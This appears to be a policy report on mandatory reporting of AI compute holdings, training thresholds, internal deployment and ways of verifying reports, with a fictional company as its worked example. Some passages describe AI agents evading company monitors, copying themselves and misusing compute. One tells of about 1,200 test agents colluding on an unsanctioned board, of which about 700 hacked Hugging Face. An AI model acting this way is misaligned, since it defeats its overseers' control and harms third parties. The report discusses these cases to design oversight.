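Chaudhry proposed a federal registry of every chip in large clusters. Chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers, owners would report what they resold, and developers would report which hardware they used for a large run. Regulators could then check an owner's report against the seller's. Google's own chips would need a special clause, since Google does not buy them in the ordinary way. Chaudhry also borrowed the order's definition of a large cluster, so a company could keep its chips out of the registry by dividing them among smaller sites.

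Reports on training runs are an older idea. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues urged the British government to require them for very large runs, and to require compute providers to check their customers. They suggested starting with a voluntary pilot. A duty to report runs applies to developers whether they rent or own their chips. But it relies on developers to declare their own runs, and it would not cover a finished model being used inside the company.

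| Where the duty attaches | Who reports | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Makers, buyers and resellers | Large holdings, including chips that later change hands | How the owner uses the chips; chips a company makes for itself, unless the law names them |
| Cluster | The owner or operator | The capacity for a very large run, with no sale or customer needed | Fleets divided into smaller or slowly connected clusters; how the owner uses them |
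| Training run | The developer | The making of a very large model, on owned or rented chips | Smaller runs, inference and internal use; any run the developer conceals |

The gaps overlap less if the duty applies to the total number of chips a company owns or controls, wherever they are and however they are connected. The company could not avoid reporting by dividing its fleet. It would break the total down by site and use, and add details of any very large run. The duty on training runs would also have to cover developers that rent their chips, since they own too few to report.

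### Malaysia's plan

Malaysia is preparing its own disclosure duty. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many graphics processors they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that companies would also have to disclose electricity use and the identities of their largest customers, and that the government intends to monitor data centres throughout their working lives.

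The duty will cover only chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expected to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. Most operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and companies that provide only the building and electricity may not know who is using the chips.

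The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December the minister told parliament he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said. American exporters must send BIS monthly reports on many of these shipments, so the US government may know more about the chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's own government does.

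Electricity use does not reliably show how many chips an owner has. Tom's Hardware notes that the H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws that much in practice. Servers, cooling and storage also use power, in amounts that vary by site, while chips that have not been installed use none and may sit in a warehouse for months.

The plan would still make the California company in Johor disclose its chips and electricity use, even though the company has no tenants. But Malaysia's purpose is to stop chips leaving the country illegally. When the minister was asked whether he would investigate a company accused of channelling chips to Chinese users, he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought them for its own use in its data centres. The announced reporting fields would not show what an owner does with its chips either.

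### A specimen report

Tarnbrook Systems, a fictional American company, has 120,000 H100s in Texas and 80,000 in Ohio. It trains its own models, sells access to them and doesn't rent out chips. Under the BIS draft, only the Texas cluster would have passed the threshold. If Tarnbrook had put 100,000 chips at each site, neither cluster would have passed, because each would have been capable of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

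The draft below applies the reporting duty to all the compute a company holds and keeps BIS's filing date. Its fields draw on MIRI's list, with additions on internal use and access. The right-hand column adapts MIRI's proposal to sort information into three tiers of confidentiality. "Recipients" means the official bodies that receive the full report.

| Field | Tarnbrook's entry | Who may see it |
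|---|---|---|
| Date and period | Filed 15 January 2027; covers 1 October to 31 December 2026 and plans up to 15 July 2027 | Public |
| Chips owned or controlled | 200,000 Nvidia H100s, including those of subsidiaries and joint ventures | Public |
| Peak speed | About 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers; 3.17 billion TPP | Public |
| Sites and connections | Texas 120,000 chips, Ohio 80,000; links of 400 gigabits per second within each site, slower between them | States public; addresses and network plans for recipients |
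| Changes | None sold or scrapped in six months; 20,000 more H100s due in Ohio in May 2027 | Recipients; public after a year |
| Power | 140 megawatts rated for the chips alone; 270 megawatts average on the meters, with cooling | Public |
| Chip-hours available | 441.6 million (200,000 chips for 92 days of 24 hours) | Public |
| Largest training run | 144 million chip-hours | Recipients; public after a year |
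| Other training and experiments | 88 million chip-hours | Recipients; public after a year |
| Inference for customers | 110 million chip-hours | Recipients; public after a year |
| Internal use of own models | 66 million chip-hours (previous quarter: 18 million) | Recipients; public after a year |
| Idle or under repair | 33.6 million chip-hours | Recipients; public after a year |
| Runs above 10²⁶ operations | One finished: 100,000 chips for 60 days, about 1.8 × 10²⁶. One planned: 120,000 chips from 1 March for about 110 days, about 4 × 10²⁶ | Recipients |
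| Access to unreleased models | 2,300 employees; 14 of them can use a version without safeguards | Recipients |
| Emergency shutdown | Names of those who can order it; tested time to cut power to all chips, 25 minutes | Few named officials |
| Signed by | Head of infrastructure and chief compliance officer; copy to every director | Recipients |

An official could test an entry by comparing the reported operations with the most the chips could have performed. For the finished run, 100,000 H100s running for 60 days could perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Tarnbrook reports 1.8 × 10²⁶, or 35% of the maximum. A reported 5 × 10²⁶ would be implausible, and a reported 10²⁵ would give the official reason to ask what the chips did for the rest of the time.

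Internal use in the specimen more than tripled in a quarter. Sixty-six million chip-hours equal nearly 30,000 H100s running day and night for the quarter on the company's own work. Neither the order's cluster duty nor the draft's triggers would have revealed this, because Tarnbrook bought no chips for it and trained no models.

A company does not have to include algorithms, training data or model weights on the form, so an official can learn how the company divides its computing power without learning how its models work.

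### Who should receive the report

The BIS draft directed every notification to a single mailbox at one agency. The Defense Production Act bars disclosure of the information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence, and the draft did not provide for sending copies to Congress.

There are good reasons to choose an agency like BIS. It already handles chip exports and can act faster than a committee. Bullock also points out that an agency learns which questions to ask by collecting this sort of information over time. BIS justified the rule as a way to limit the "risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors", and reporting to the executive makes sense for that purpose.

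The arrangement makes less sense if the danger might come from the executive. Forethought lists heads of state among those most likely to seize power with AI. Reports like Tarnbrook's would show a president with such plans which companies had the most computing power, where it was, and which 14 people could use the strongest model without safeguards. The same statute, the Defense Production Act, would also give him leverage over the companies. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, complain that the Act lets the President plan industry centrally for defence purposes and "lacks checks and balances and transparency requirements". They were writing about past uses of the Act, but their complaint applies here.

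The reports should go to the executive and also to recipients who do not answer to the president. If the executive did not receive them, company leaders would go unwatched by the body best able to stop them.

Forethought recommends that developers share how they use their compute, that governments make this compulsory, and that both the executive and the legislature have technical expertise. In the United States, the natural second recipient after BIS is the GAO, Congress's auditor. The company should send both bodies the same file on the same day, because BIS could delay or edit reports if it were responsible for forwarding them. The leaders of both parties on the relevant committees should be able to read the reports, so that the president's allies could not bury one by ignoring it.

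IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggests instead that BIS might sort the reports and pass them to other bodies under published criteria. IAPS is a think tank. Its approach would work well for a warning about a software vulnerability, which particular agencies need quickly, but badly for a warning about the White House, because BIS would decide who received it.

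Sharing the information more widely increases the risk of theft because each copy is another target. SIIA reminded BIS of recent breaches of government systems. Some details could do great damage if stolen. MIRI compares algorithmic secrets to weapons designs, and puts cybersecurity details and the location of model weights in the same tier. But it also insists that sensitivity should not excuse weak reporting.

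Much of this drawback disappears if the law separates information about compute from information about models. Forethought also wants developers to share information about capabilities, which is considerably more sensitive. A company's chip count and training hours would help a foreign intelligence service much less than a description of its training methods, and outsiders already estimate several of these figures. The breakdown by use has commercial value, because a competitor could see that Tarnbrook was shifting compute from customers to research, but delaying publication by a year would remove most of that value. A company's work for the armed forces could go in a classified annex.

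Publishing the figures would also let independent researchers compare them with their own estimates and with what the company tells investors. Officials could not suppress figures that were already public.

Employees also need a way to report concerns, because a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's models would not disclose the plan in a quarterly report. Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS directly, and IAPS proposed a similar one for staff and outside parties. Employees should be able to go to the congressional auditor instead, in case their concern is about the government. Involving many teams in each report, which the Chamber complained about, would make the figures harder to falsify, because several infrastructure, modelling and legal staff would have to cooperate in a false entry or ignore it.

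### What should follow an alarming report

BIS's draft rule let the agency respond to a report only by asking more questions. According to Bullock, a company that failed to answer would have faced civil and criminal penalties. But the rule set no consequences for a company that truthfully reported something alarming, so any further action would have required another law.

The law should list the signs that require a response, so that officials don't have to decide under pressure whether to act on them. These might include a doubling of internal use within a quarter, a very large run that the company had not announced, or a small group with sole access to the most capable model. The internal use in Tarnbrook's report would require a response.

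Tarnbrook might have used its models to write software for its own engineers, in which case 66 million chip-hours would be surprising but harmless. BIS and the congressional auditor should therefore first ask what the work was, who ordered it and which model did it. A company that keeps proper records could answer within the seven days that the draft allowed for clarifications.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, officials need to see the machines and speak to the people who schedule work on them. Section 705 already refers to inspections and sworn testimony, but only for the purposes of the Defense Production Act. A new law should give these powers for the reporting duty itself, and let the auditor use them even if BIS does not want to.

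Stopping the work is a much larger step than reporting it. MIRI wants owners to describe how they would shut a cluster down and who could order the shutdown. It mentions a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch. A shutdown plan is sensible for fires as well as for dangerous AI. But a president who could order any company to shut down its chips could use that authority against a rival or a critic.

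A court should therefore have to approve any stop order, which either recipient could apply for. The order should cover specific work for a limited time, perhaps two weeks before the judge reviews it, and should not let the government take over the machines or the models. Officials would have to persuade the judge with evidence from the inspection, since a jump in a quarterly figure proves very little. Getting approval would be slow in an emergency, so a law might allow a stop of a day or two before the hearing.

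If the concern is about the government's own use of a company's chips, the agency cannot lead the inquiry. The auditor would have to take the concern to the congressional leaders of both parties, who can question officials, hold public hearings and withhold funding. The law would also have to protect the company from losing contracts or licences for answering them truthfully.

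## Setting thresholds for training, inference and internal use

Tarnbrook has to file its report only if its 200,000 chips exceed a threshold that legislators have set in law. Thresholds are easiest to set for training, because a training run has a beginning, an end and a size. Three laws already use the size of a training run to decide which developers have duties. Those duties apply equally to Google, which trains on its own chips, and OpenAI, which rents them. The laws therefore close part of the gap that customer checks leave, because they apply regardless of who owns the chips.

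### How to count the operations

A language model learns from text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The rule also works for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, if one counts only the parameters in use.

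An outsider who doesn't know these figures can count from the hardware instead. This requires the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For a run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days, the sum goes as follows:

- An H100 peaks at 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second on 16-bit numbers. At 34% utilisation it manages about 336 trillion.
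- Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in that time.
- Dividing 10²⁶ by 2.6 × 10²¹ gives about 38,000 chips.

On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need 34 days and a million would need about three and a half. The million-chip figure is more a limit than a forecast, because nobody is known to have linked that many chips for one run, and utilisation would probably fall at that scale. But Epoch AI estimates that each of the five largest developers had roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a run with this much computation no longer takes up most of a leading developer's fleet.

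Heim and colleagues estimate instead that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, also at 34% utilisation. They give no chip speed, but their figure implies about 630 teraFLOP per second instead of 989. A speed of 989 with a utilisation of about 22% would also give 60,000 chips. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, and a law would have to choose one if it stated its threshold in chips. Stating the threshold in operations avoids that choice, because the developer has the real figures.

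The American rules of 2023 also had mismatched thresholds for clusters and training runs. The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which the BIS draft kept, was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so a company with 38,000 could have finished a reportable training run every quarter without owning a reportable cluster. An ownership threshold that matched the training threshold would be about 38,000 H100s, or about 19,000 if legislators also wanted to cover six-month runs.

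### The thresholds in force

| Law | Threshold in operations | What counts towards it | What officials learn about a run | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10²⁵ | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including the making of synthetic data | A notice within two weeks | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Nothing until release, apart from summaries of internal-use risks | Since January 2026 |
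| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California, plus the identity of large developers | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it. The second condition matters more, because a hundred thousand H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in three and a half days. If the two weeks ran only from reaching the threshold, they could end long after training had finished. A recital to the Act justifies early notice on the ground that developers have to allocate computing power in advance and therefore know beforehand that a model will reach the threshold. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. These terms come from the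 2024 text, and a developer should check them against the amendments of July 2026.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Including these later stages matters because developers have been moving more of their computing into them.

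New York adopted the same definition. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that an earlier version also required the run to have cost more than $100 million in computing. Dropping the cost test changes little at first, because a run of 38,000 H100s for 90 days uses about 83 million chip-hours and so costs more than $100 million at any price above $1.21 per chip-hour. But as newer chips do more work per dollar, a 10²⁶ run would eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the earlier definition.

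Neither state requires a developer to announce a training run. A developer must publish a report on a model when it releases the model or a substantially changed version of it. New York comes closest to a register, because from 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, contacts and main owners. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026.

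Like a customer form at a bank, the statement identifies the company, so the state would learn only Google's identity from a truthful one. However, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the scheme. That office might be able to add a line for chips and operations without new legislation. A company would probably object that the clause covers only identity, and no court has considered it.

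Both states reserve their heaviest duties, including the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, for developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This exempts small companies, but it also exempts rich ones that sell nothing, so revenue is a very poor measure of size for compute owners that work in private. A start-up that raised several billion dollars, bought 100,000 H100s and kept its models to itself would have to report any critical safety incident to California but would have few other duties there.

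Governments are not covered either. New York defines a "person" through a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", and it exempts the Empire AI Consortium, a research computing project that the state backs.

### Why a fixed number weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. At the rate MIRI cited to BIS, a halving about every eight months, the compute needed falls to a tenth in about 27 months. A model as good as one that took 10²⁶ operations when California enacted SB 53 would need only 10²⁵ by the end of 2027, and would fall below the law's threshold. The estimate is rough and the trend could slow, but legislators should expect a fixed threshold to become a less accurate marker of whatever it was meant to identify.

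A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, companies well behind the leaders will cross 10²⁶ operations with unremarkable models. California tried to prepare for both problems by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify this. But any change needs another act of the legislature. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, which is quicker but gives officials more power over who is regulated.

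A developer can also move computing outside the count by having a very large model write training material for a smaller one, which then picks up much of the larger model's knowledge. The EU's recitals include the computing that produces such synthetic data. SB 53's list does not mention it, although a regulator could argue that it belongs to the training run.

Another weak point in SB 53 is its definition of a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. The definitions count affiliates' revenue but not their operations. On a literal reading, two sister companies could each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to the same model, and neither would be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading. A drafter can avoid the problem by counting all the compute that any affiliate contributes to a model, along with all the compute used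 to train the models it descends from.

Spreading a training run over several places or many months makes its size harder for others to see, but doesn't reduce the legal total, since these laws count all the operations that go into a model. Heim and colleagues describe a developer that starts training a model with one provider and continues with another, so that neither observes a run above the threshold. They propose watching the rate of computing as well as the total. To finish 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer must average about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ per second, and a provider can notice that rate within hours. An owner with sites in several states could divide a run in the same way, which is another reason to count its whole fleet together.

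### When a fleet becomes a workforce

A finished model can do useful work on every chip its owner has. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, which gives one day's figures for the service that runs its V3 and R1 models. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, or 1,814 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, equally fast on 16-bit numbers but with slower links between chips. In 24 hours the service produced 168 billion output tokens, and a typical user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

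The whole service produced 1.94 million tokens per second, or about 1,070 per chip. At 21 tokens per second per user, each chip served about 51 conversations at once. A fleet of 100,000 H100s at the same rate would serve about 5.1 million.

Each of those conversations counts here as a copy of the model, because each can pursue a different task at the same time. (The chips hold far fewer copies of the model's weights, since a group of chips works on many conversations together.) The number of copies depends heavily on the model. If a stronger one needed ten times as much computing per token, the same fleet would run about 500,000 copies. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also read long files before writing anything, which slows them down. While they wait for other software, the chips are free for other work.

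Even half a million copies working day and night would be many times the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether they amount to a workforce depends on how well each copy does a job, which can't be determined from the number of chips. Heim and colleagues write that compute used for inference tracks how many copies are running and how fast, and that this matters for risk once the model is capable enough to do harm.

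### What to count when a job has no size

A threshold like 10²⁶ operations would never apply to anything if it were extended to inference. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 7.4 × 10¹³ operations, which an H100 at peak output could perform in less than a tenth of a second. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than a trillion such answers.

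There is also no obvious way to total the computing power used to answer requests. An agent that spends the night rewriting a program may send thousands of requests, start other agents and pass its notes to a new session in the morning. Its owner could count this as one job or thousands. A training run ends with a model, so a regulator can assign the total to that model. For inference, a law has to measure either the owner's computing capacity or the amount it used over a fixed period.

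A trigger based on capacity would cover everyone who controls more than a set number of chips. It is the hardest to evade, because owners cannot redefine what a chip is and their counts can be checked against suppliers' records. But it does not distinguish between uses, so a company that uses 100,000 chips to recommend videos would have to report along with one that uses them to run unreleased models. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads only to a short form, so capacity is a good test of who must report at all.

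A trigger based on the share of the fleet would apply when internal use passed, for example, 12% of an owner's chip-hours. It would adjust automatically as fleets grow, but it could exempt a larger user while catching a smaller one. Tarnbrook spent 15% of its chip-hours using its own models, equal to about 30,000 H100s running constantly, so it would have to report. An owner of 1.5 million chips that spent 10% on internal use would not, although it would be using 150,000 chips, five times as many. The larger owner could also double its internal use without changing the percentage, as long as the rest of its computing doubled too.

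The number of agents comes closest to what people worry about, but each company can decide for itself what counts as an agent. A company limited to 50,000 agents could give each one ten tasks in turn, or run fewer agents faster. Heim and colleagues suggest other features that might set thresholds for models in use, including how much access a model has to the outside world and how little direct supervision it gets. These are better tests than a count of agents, because a thousand agents that can run programs and open network connections without approval deserve more attention than a million that only suggest replies to emails.

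A workable rule could use capacity to decide who reports and the absolute amount of internal inference to decide who must explain more. The inference threshold might reasonably start at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s running constantly, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At DeepSeek's rate, that would run about half a million copies. Tarnbrook averaged about 8,200 H100s in the quarter before its report and 30,000 in the quarter the report covers, so it would have passed this threshold just as its internal use tripled. The number is a judgement and would need yearly review, like a training threshold, because each chip will run more copies as software improves. The form should include agent counts, defined by the regulator, but they are too easy to adjust to serve as the trigger.

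### Internal use in the law

A developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside has access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. According to the paper, companies will probably keep some of their best systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. A duty to publish a report upon release would never apply to systems that are never released.

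More encouragingly, its review of more than twenty enacted and proposed American and European legal texts found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public release. SB 53 rules out that reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party, and New York's law does the same. Both laws address internal use in separate clauses.

A large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. Every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Few other rules require a company to tell a government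 anything about how it uses its own models on its own machines.

In California the developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. In New York the office has to agree to the change, and the guidance described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* specifies quarterly deadlines. New York's office can share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law lets officials share reports of incidents and of employees' concerns but does not list these summaries, so they might stay in one office. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that Illinois will add independent audits when its own law takes effect at the start of 2027.

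Neither state requires any figures, so a company could send an accurate summary that didn't show whether its staff were running 5,000 copies of a model or 5 million. Neither law defines "extensively", though a figure in chip-hours could define it.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user. A chief executive who used his company's model to plan a seizure of power would be supervising it closely, and the model would be doing what he wanted. Unless a weapon of mass destruction was involved, the danger would fall outside the definition and the summary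 would not have to mention it. The definition also excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government". Both exclusions make sense in a law about accidents and terrorists, but they leave out most of the risks that worry Forethought.

The EU's position on internal use is less clear. A recital to the AI Act exempts developers from the duties on general-purpose models when they use their own model for purely internal processes that do not affect customers or other people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always remain covered. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of research and development before a model reaches the market. There is a fair case both for covering and for exempting a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and never intends to sell it.

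### Companies watching their own machines

*AI Behind Closed Doors* directs its proposals at the companies, but leaves open whether that is the best place to intervene in the long run. Companies would limit access to their strongest internal systems to people who need it, possibly with security clearances. A technical team would monitor how staff use the systems, and a separate board would approve each internal deployment. Before using a system internally, the company would describe its capabilities and safeguards to cleared employees and the relevant agencies. In return, a government might offer help with energy supplies and security.

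The access rules are the most useful part for the danger from insiders, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to that danger. At DeepSeek's rate, 1,000 chips run about 51,000 copies, but they would be only half a percent of Tarnbrook's fleet, too few for any sensible compute threshold to catch. If the 14 people who can use Tarnbrook's model without safeguards took over those chips, only the access records would show it. A change in who has unrestricted access to an unreleased model should therefore trigger a report regardless of the amount of computing. An approval board would help less here, since the company's leaders would choose its members.

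The agents themselves may also use chips in ways that nobody approved. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that receives computing time for an experiment and uses it instead to get past the company's monitors, copy itself to other machines or search for unknown security flaws. The paper grew out of a workshop of 20 people and has co-authors from Chinese and Western institutions. Its second recommendation is that developers build tools to detect serious misuse of compute by internal agents, including unauthorised training runs and excessive inference. The tools might combine monitoring with a compute limit for each experiment. They should also withstand agents that try to defeat them, unless the company has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

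Clymer and colleagues tie this advice to a stage of capability rather than an amount of compute. Developers should have the tools by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering, which they define as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. At a later stage, agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run. By then, developers should be rapidly telling their home governments about any new catastrophic risk, including risks from systems used only internally.

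These thresholds are meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on goals, and the paper describes them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They would make poor legal triggers anyway, because only the company can judge its own productivity and it would have a strong incentive to delay reporting that it had crossed one. The question about laying off half the engineers would still belong in the annual questionnaire, because an official would learn more from an answer that changed from no to yes than from a report of another 20,000 chips.

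### Scale and late discovery

Anthropic counted about 30,000 of its agents working at once in 2026. They would occupy only about 600 H100s if each used as much computing as a DeepSeek conversation, and about 6,000 if each needed ten times as much. Even the larger number is roughly half a percent of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A trigger set at 10,000 H100s would therefore miss the agents either way. Lowering it to 500 would catch them, but it would also catch a good deal of ordinary office software.

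Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 incident report. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

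At DeepSeek's rate, 1,200 agents would need about two dozen H100s, or a few hundred if each agent used ten times as much compute. No compute threshold could have detected this, and even with full access to its own machines, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it. A quarterly report filed on 15 July would have omitted the attack and still been accurate to the best of the company's knowledge.

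Incident reporting suits such a case better, but the state laws might not have required a report. Their definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. One clause requires none of these and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were in a test, and an official could have replied that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The outcome would probably have depended on whether anyone could show an increased risk of catastrophe.

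A duty for compute owners should specify in advance that they must give notice whenever agents use computing power or network access outside their assigned work, on a scale the company did not authorise, even if nobody is hurt. New York's limit of 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred would suit this duty, while California's 15 days would be too long. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 23 July at the latest, a week after the victim made the incident public.

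## Checking whether the reports are true

Tarnbrook writes every figure in its own report. It might understate how many chips it has to stay below a threshold, record work on an unreleased model as customer work, or leave a small site off the list. An official who wants to catch this needs evidence that someone else produced or that the company would find hard to alter.

The table lists the available checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most intrusive.

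| Check | What it measures | Who must cooperate | What it cannot show | Sign of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records or a chip registry | Chips delivered to the owner | Chip makers and resellers | Whether the chips are running, and on what | Suppliers count more chips than the owner |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines | Nobody | The chips inside | An undeclared site, or one too big for its declared chips |
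| Electricity meters | Power drawn | The power company; the owner, if it generates its own | The exact number of chips | A draw outside the expected range |
| Compute accounting | Chip-hours available and used | The owner's infrastructure staff | What the work was for | Hours that do not add up, or gaps in the logs |
| Workload classification | Whether a job behaves like training or inference | The owner, plus an outsider to run the test | Which model ran, and for whom | A job that does not match its declaration |
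| Inspection and audit | Machines on site, records, controls | The owner | Sites nobody has declared | Missing or extra machines |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company trains and uses its models | Company leaders and staff | Anything outside the agreed scope | Conclusions that differ from the company's |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | One employee | Anything no insider will report | A disclosure |

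### Suppliers and satellites

A chip maker knows how many chips it delivered and to whom. If suppliers' records showed 230,000 H100s going to Tarnbrook, which declared 200,000, an official would ask about the other 30,000. There could be an innocent explanation. Tarnbrook might have sold them years ago, or be storing them until a building is ready. The registry that Chaudhry proposed to BIS in 2024 would record resales. It should also record scrapped chips, because otherwise it would overcount the chips in use by more every year.

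A registry fails more seriously when the two totals agree because both leave out the same chips. That could happen if an affiliate bought them under another name and nobody connected the affiliate to the owner. Google's own chips would also be missing unless the foundry or Broadcom reported them. A registry covers only the kinds of chip it names. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, deals only with specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards to later research.

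Checking a site with satellite images requires nobody's permission. The images can reveal a site months before it opens, because the building, cooling plant and substation usually go up before the chips arrive. They are most useful for dedicated AI sites, such as SpaceXAI's two in Memphis, and much less useful for a campus that also serves search and video. They cannot show that an owner has replaced old chips with faster ones in the same building.

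Electricity use gives a better idea of what is happening inside a data centre. A cluster big enough to matter draws tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that monitoring power can reveal large clusters and give a rough estimate of their computing capacity. Power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

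### Tarnbrook's electricity bill

Tarnbrook declares 200,000 H100s. The chips alone are rated at 140 megawatts, but its metered power draw averaged 270 megawatts over the quarter. Servers, networking and cooling account for some of the difference, and checking the declaration requires estimating how much.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw a little over 25 megawatts before cooling, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. Tarnbrook's fleet would therefore draw about 250 megawatts if every server ran at full power. The company reports that its chips were idle or under repair for 7.6% of the hours. The estimates below assume that an idle server draws a quarter of its maximum power. The other assumptions are round numbers chosen to show a plausible range.

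| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of a busy server, as a share of its maximum | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Average draw of all servers | 178 MW | 201 MW | 224 MW |
| Addition for cooling and losses | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Expected at the meter | 196 MW | 241 MW | 291 MW |
| Metered | 270 MW | 270 MW | 270 MW |
| Metered minus expected | +74 MW | +29 MW | −21 MW |
| H100s that would explain the excess | 72,000 | 22,500 | None |

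The metered draw lies within the range, so this evidence could not support an accusation against Tarnbrook. An honest company could have filed this report, but so could a company that cools its buildings efficiently, does not push its servers hard and has 72,000 undeclared H100s. That is nearly twice the 38,000 needed to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

Suppose an official trusts the middle column and asks about the extra 29 megawatts. Tarnbrook may have storage and ordinary servers that the estimate left out. Or the chips it reported as idle may have been working, which would raise the expected draw to 255 megawatts and explain about half of the excess. If undeclared chips explain all of it, their number depends on the chip model. For example, 29 megawatts would run roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together are rated as fast as about 36,000 H100s.

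Power use well below the expected range would also need explaining. The company might have chips that it has not installed, might have overstated its hours of use, or might generate some of its electricity on site, where the power company's meter does not count it.

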